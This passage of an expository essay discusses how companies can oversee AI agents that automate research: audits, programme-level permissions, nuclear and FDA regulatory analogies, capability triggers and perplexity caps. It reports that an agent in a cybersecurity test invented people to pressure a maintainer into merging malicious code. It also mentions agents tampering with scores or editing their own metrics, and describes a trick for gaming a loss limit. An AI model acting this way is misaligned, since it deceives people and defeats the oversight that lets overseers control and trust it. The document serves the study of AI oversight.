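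The auditors first study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, too soon for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The team can use AI tools to find and display information, but not to work out answers. At least one team member must be able to answer each important question. The team must thoroughly understand the design, code and research process, and know the findings well. Nobody has to explain the model's internal behavior, since researchers in general often can't.

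The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problems and the auditors have checked the fixes. An executive becomes responsible for meeting the deadline. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. A team that doesn't attend its meeting in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until the meeting takes place. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

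Auditors can check only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability $P$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

rounded up. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90. If only one contribution in a thousand would fail, it takes about 4,600. The audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them for, and bad at finding a single careless approval. Auditors can improve the odds by looking first at work with signs of trouble, such as large changes that drew no comments.

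No frontier company has tried the scheme yet, and the grading rules are untested. The auditors may also depend on the company for money or access. Perhaps more important, a person can understand a decision without having made it. In the farming trial, a coin settled most of the specialists' choices, but they could remember those choices and give good reasons for them, so many would probably have passed an audit. Auditors could also ask which alternatives the team considered, who suggested them and what would have changed the team's mind.

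### Oversight demand and capacity

Planted proposals and audits test particular people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for a company's whole research process. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the company's ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight people actually achieve.

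In the earlier example, approving every run takes 10,000 hours of review a day. A company with 100 reviewers has only 800 hours available, so the gap is at least 9,200 hours. If only one run in a thousand needs a person, demand falls to ten hours, but the gap closes only if reviewers spend those ten hours reviewing. A company with plenty of capacity can still get little real review if its reviewers are busy with other work or sign without reading.

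Automation can move these quantities in either direction. Agents produce more experiments to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. But agents also leave detailed logs, which AI tools can help people read. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, what agents have permission to do, and how often they try to subvert the process, to see which effect is larger. They also suggest that companies look back at serious errors to find out who or what had reviewed them and how long they went unnoticed.

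Some evidence suggests that human time is already scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. According to Neely, the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent managing agents and checking their output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. This may mean that people are investing more in oversight or that agents need more of it. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures has a level at which a company must slow down, so a company could carry on even if it saw its oversight gap grow every month.

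### When approval is a real decision

This evidence leaves open whether people can judge an agent's proposal. No one in the farming trial was shown a bad option, and low review rates reflect how companies use their reviewers more than what those reviewers could do. Twenty reviewers splitting 60 requests a day could each spend two hours and 40 minutes per request, which is long enough to read the code, ask for another test and talk to a colleague who disagrees.

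People have also caught agents in difficult circumstances. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed after a cybersecurity test. An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. A human reviewer with formal authority over the change spotted the attempt and used that authority to stop it. The institute still regards this as a narrow escape, because in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent, and a more capable one might have succeeded.

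The dissenting report that OpenAI requires for frontier training also makes approvers more likely to find out the answer for themselves, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. Personal responsibility may help too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and relied less on automation.

Showing approvers the choices an agent made without being asked could also help. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes two studies in which people deferred less when they could see these choices. They also took longer or found the work harder, so a company that judges its approval software by speed would probably remove the feature. Neither study tested coding agents or decisions with real stakes.

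According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best case for both sides. Asking first is probably not enough, since participants in their trial often switched after taking a side. But if approvers write down their view before they read the recommendation, a company can at least see how often they change their minds.

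For small experiments, approvers can do even better by having someone else repeat the decisive run. Ten repeats of a five-minute run cost less than two dollars, and a script can launch them with fresh seeds without involving the agent that made the proposal. A safety argument has no score to reproduce, so the approver has to find somebody who can follow it without the agent's help.

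## Approving programmes and capability levels instead of runs

A company cannot give real attention to 60,000 requests a day, but it can oversee agents' work without reviewing each run. It could approve a whole research programme in advance and have software enforce the limits. Or it could let the runs go ahead and require a human decision once its models have improved by a set amount, regardless of which runs caused the improvement.

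### One permission for 5,000 runs

Suppose a team wants its agents to spend a month looking for cheaper ways to pretrain a model. A permission for this invented programme might read:

| Term | What the permission allows |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find changes to the optimizer and the data filters that lower pretraining loss |
| Models | New models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained from random weights; no existing checkpoints |
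| Data | Four named collections of public text and code; nothing written by another model |
| Access | No internet, no tools for the models, no changes to the metric, the monitors or the main recipe; results stay in the programme's own storage |
| Total | 5,000 runs or 2 × 10²² FLOP, whichever comes first |
| Largest single run | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Expiry | 30 days after signature |
| Events that end it early | An agent breaks a term or tampers with a score; an alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes; the best recipe so far needs less than 80% of the computation that the starting recipe needed |

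At the chip speed and prices assumed earlier, chip time would cost about $28,000 for the whole programme and $139 for its largest run. A reviewer who spent a full working day on the plan would add $1,600. Reviewing each of the 5,000 runs for ten minutes would cost $167,000, six times as much as the chip time.

Software can enforce every term of an approval except the purpose. The program that assigns chips can refuse a job that is too large or that loads an existing checkpoint, but someone has to read a sample of the runs to check that they are about optimizers and data filters.

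Suppose run 3,172 trains a model of 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with a different optimizer. The run uses 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and costs $15. It reaches the same loss as the old recipe with 40% less computation. If that saving held for a pretraining run the size of Llama 3.1's, it would be worth about $21 million.

The run stays within every limit on size, models, data and access. Because of the last event in the table, the agents repeat the run with fresh seeds, the permission ends, and a person decides whether the work should continue and who may see the result. If the table left that event out, the agents could spend the other 1,828 runs building on the discovery before anybody heard of it. The repeats take little compute and would show whether the discovery is real. Even a 20% saving would lower the score by about ten times the random variation between runs, given the loss curve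 and noise assumed earlier.

The event compares the best recipe with the one the programme started from, so twenty small gains count as much as one large one. But only gains that show up in small models can trigger it. Suppose the new optimizer saves 8% at the size of run 3,172 and 40% at the size of Llama 3.1. On the same kind of curve, that requires an exponent $b'$ only about 3% larger than $b$. Small runs would probably not reveal that difference, so the permission would last its full term, and the larger saving would appear only when someone trained a large model.

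The company could also fail to notice a large combined gain if it approves many programmes separately. If ten programmes each found a different 15% saving, none would reach its own limit, yet together they would cut the computation by about 80% if the savings compounded fully. Even if the savings overlapped considerably, the total would far exceed what any approver had agreed to. Somebody therefore has to test the programmes' results together.

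### The rule for nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1962. Reactor operators make too many changes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve each one, so a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets them make some changes and run some tests without asking first.

The operator compares each proposal with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with accidents. Under the current text, as reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment if the proposal would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. They have fairly close counterparts in AI research:

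| A plant must ask first if a change would | Possible counterpart for a research programme |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident or malfunction more than minimally likelier | Make a known failure, such as an escape from a sandbox, more likely |
| Make its consequences more than minimally worse | Give a model access that would let the same failure do more damage |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Make possible a failure that the safety case does not cover |
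| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Loosen a limit on the sandbox |
| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | Change the metric or the safety tests |

None of the criteria concerns the cost of a change or the amount of equipment involved. The operator applies them itself, keeps a written evaluation of each decision, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. That interval is long for AI research, where OpenAI's spending on agents doubled twice in about two months.

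The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the last criterion in a 1999 revision. Its *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that without it, an operator might revise its analysis first, then use the revised analysis to show that a later change needed no approval. An agent allowed to edit its own metric could do the same.

The NRC also worried about operators evaluating several changes together, because one might offset another and make the set look harmless. This complicates the case for approving twenty recipe changes at once. A joint test detects harms that add up, but if one change makes a model refuse more harmful requests and another makes it refuse fewer, the test may show no difference. Someone who later removes the first change will then unknowingly make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The approver therefore needs results for each change as well as for the whole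 set.

The NRC accepted something close to approval at adoption for equipment installation. An operator may install and test equipment at its own risk while waiting for permission to use it, provided the installation and the test don't need approval themselves.

The rule is weaker at limiting the total effect of many small changes, because the operator compares each change with the plant as earlier changes have left it. In the draft of May 1999, NRC staff treated an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the remaining gap between the calculated value and a regulatory guideline. Suppose the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 5 units and the guideline is 25. The first change may add up to 2 units, the next 1.8, and so on. If each change adds the maximum, the dose is about 18 units after ten changes and 22.6 after twenty. It never reaches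 25, and a stricter guideline for that type of accident may limit it to a lower dose.

The NRC's expert advisers disagreed about whether this was good enough (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Final Rule*, 1999). The committee wanted the NRC to justify the 10% better and explain how it would keep frequent use from eroding safety margins. Some members thought the guideline was protective enough because it limited the total as well as each step. Graham Wallis replied that repeated 10% cuts would eventually leave effectively no margin. He argued that margins exist because predictions are uncertain, and that nobody had shown that the uncertainty had shrunk.

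Both positions make sense for a reactor, which has a guideline value that serves as a limit. AI companies have no agreed limit on how capable a model may become, so the total gain would be unlimited if each programme measured its gains from where the previous one finished. A company borrowing this rule should keep the NRC's criteria but measure from the last recipe that a person approved.

### Medical devices that keep learning

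The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a new submission each time.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company should describe its planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. In the plan, the company would state where the scans come from, how it keeps its test scans separate, and what accuracy the new version must reach. If a version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan.

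The assessment has to cover each change separately and the cumulative effect of them all. A manufacturer can do this beforehand because the FDA expects a plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2022 law behind these plans allows that comparison only with the version the FDA cleared, not with one changed later under a plan, so these changes don't shift the baseline for later products.

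This approach is a poor fit for a search like Karpathy's, since nobody could have listed the agent's 700 changes in advance. It suits retraining a monitor much better. A company could approve weekly retraining for six months on condition that each new version catches at least as many common cases, and at least as many rare ones, as the version people last approved. The earlier example of a monitor that caught more cases overall but missed more of the rare ones would fail that test without anyone reviewing it. The nuclear rule is better suited to an open-ended search because it works for changes that nobody predicted.

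### Testing what has accumulated

Both kinds of permission depend on someone anticipating what could go wrong. Regular tests of the company's best models require fewer assumptions, because they can detect an improvement whether it came from one large run or 5,000 small ones.

Capability levels may also be a better guide than the size of a run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and in many cases far less. A rule that required approval only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not have applied to most of the Claude models released that year.

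Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work this way, with a trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute and a time limit. The time limit was three months in the first version, from September 2023, and the company lengthened it to six in October 2024. Twelve rounds of savings like those in Karpathy's loop would have reached the fourfold trigger even if no run had grown.

Version 3, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, replaced these triggers with Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. A calendar is simpler to follow than an estimate of effective compute, but it doesn't adjust when research speeds up. Doubling the growth rate, which is roughly the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, would turn a fourfold increase in effective compute over six months into a sixteenfold increase.

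A company can allow for this by acting before its models reach the level it is worried about. Suppose it must not pass a capability level $D$ without new safeguards. It should then act once the measured level reaches

$$D - r\,\Delta - 1.64\,\sigma$$

where $r$ is the monthly rise in capability, $\Delta$ is the number of months between tests, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the test. The factor 1.64 keeps the chance of a misleadingly low score to about 5%.

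On Epoch AI's public Capabilities Index, the frontier has risen by 16.6 points a year, a figure that Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites. With an assumed standard error of 2 points, the company would have to act this far below $D$:

| Months between tests | At the usual pace | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.6 points | 19.9 points |
| 3 | 7.4 points | 11.6 points |
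| 1 | 4.7 points | 6.0 points |

With tests every six months, the margin equals about eight months of progress at the usual pace, so a company would have strong commercial reasons to reduce it. Monthly tests make it much smaller. Most of the remaining margin is due to measurement error, which more frequent tests of the same kind don't reduce much.

The error itself depends on having tests of the right difficulty. The index estimates a capability $c$ for each model and a difficulty $d$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

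$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c-d)}}$$

where $k$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Once $c$ is far above $d$, every strong model scores close to 100% and the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Mistakes in the questions bring that point forward. Understanding AI puts the share of faulty questions in MMLU, a once-standard test of general knowledge, at around 6.5%, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 had already reached 90.2%.

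The formula for the margin also assumes steady progress, but an agent could find a large improvement the day after a test, or somebody could put the tested model into a much better harness, as in the AIDE² experiment. Companies should therefore test a model with the best harness they have and retest it when the harness improves.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI wants limits of this general kind for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond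 our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The proposal contains no number. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure eight days earlier. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

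Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 0.01 \approx 1.15$ and the perplexity is about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty was therefore about that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

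OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

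Perplexity suits this purpose better than FLOP. If small experiments make a training method twice as efficient, a run of the same size ends with a lower loss, and a perplexity limit accounts for that however many runs it took to find the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who similarly argues that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computation because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

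*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several problems that Pachocki acknowledged with limiting perplexity. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular danger, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think the first problem is easy to fix, because a third party could put together one test set for all companies. The test would also have to measure loss per byte, because a tokenizer that fits 10% more code into each token raises the loss per token by 10%, from 0.76 to 0.84, without making the model any worse.

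### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit by itself. The clearest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
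| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the other three | 137 |

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining, much of it from RL. A limit on loss would not have detected this gain. It would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so they aren't comparable with the points in the table of testing intervals. The order of the models is still enough for Kaplan's argument.

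A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that changes to training could raise the loss at almost no cost while leaving the model just as strong. For example, a company could scatter a meaningless marker through its training data so that it made up a tenth of all tokens. The model would learn to give the marker a 10% probability and every real token only 90% of the probability it would otherwise get. On clean test code the loss would rise by $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, nearly half the improvement from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76. When the model was in use, the company's software would block the marker.

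An auditor who looked at the data would spot this trick immediately. In subtler cases, Larsen and colleagues point out, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company could have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could affect the score. They propose that competent auditors read the training code and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden.

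Kaplan's last objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous path. Flawed scoring in RL can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit on pretraining would therefore push agents' experiments towards the stage of training where a short run can do the most harm.

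Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much of the gap a limit would close

Ivanov roughly estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued under a perfectly enforced cap.

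Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. The real figure may well be higher, because none of the developers whose models Ivanov studied was working under a cap. A capped company would move chips and agents to whatever the cap left out, much as OpenAI's researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Larsen and colleagues think RL alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because some slowdown is better than none and companies could add other limits later.

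Even within pretraining, a cap doesn't stop agents from finding improvements. A company at the limit could use a method that is twice as efficient to reach the same loss with half the compute, and perhaps with a smaller model that takes less compute to run, which would let it run more agents. It could also save up improvements for later. If agents doubled efficiency every six months and the cap stayed in place for 18 months, the first run after the cap was raised could use a method eight times as efficient. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn that a thief could use the stored improvements too. They would limit research on pretraining methods as well as large runs, which again raises the problem of how to approve small experiments.

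A broader index, like the one Kaplan prefers, detects more changes. It would have registered the jump from GPT-4o to o3, and it can reflect a better harness if testers use one. But it measures what a model can do, so it would hardly change if someone fine-tuned a frontier model to stop refusing harmful requests, or replaced a monitor with one that missed rare cases. Those changes would still need separate approval.

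Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a much simpler rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. As a first step, for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

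The waiting period requires no perplexity score and gives testers two weeks with a new model before that model starts to influence its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. Over six generations of models, it would add only twelve weeks. It also lets the previous model keep launching experiments throughout the two weeks.

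Two weeks would be more useful if the test results affected work already under way. A company could have every programme's approval expire when the company's best model crosses an agreed capability level. The agents in the 5,000-run programme would then have to stop and wait for a new signature, even if their own runs had found nothing. They would have to stop because a stronger model would be choosing the remaining experiments, and whoever signed the original approval had not agreed to that.
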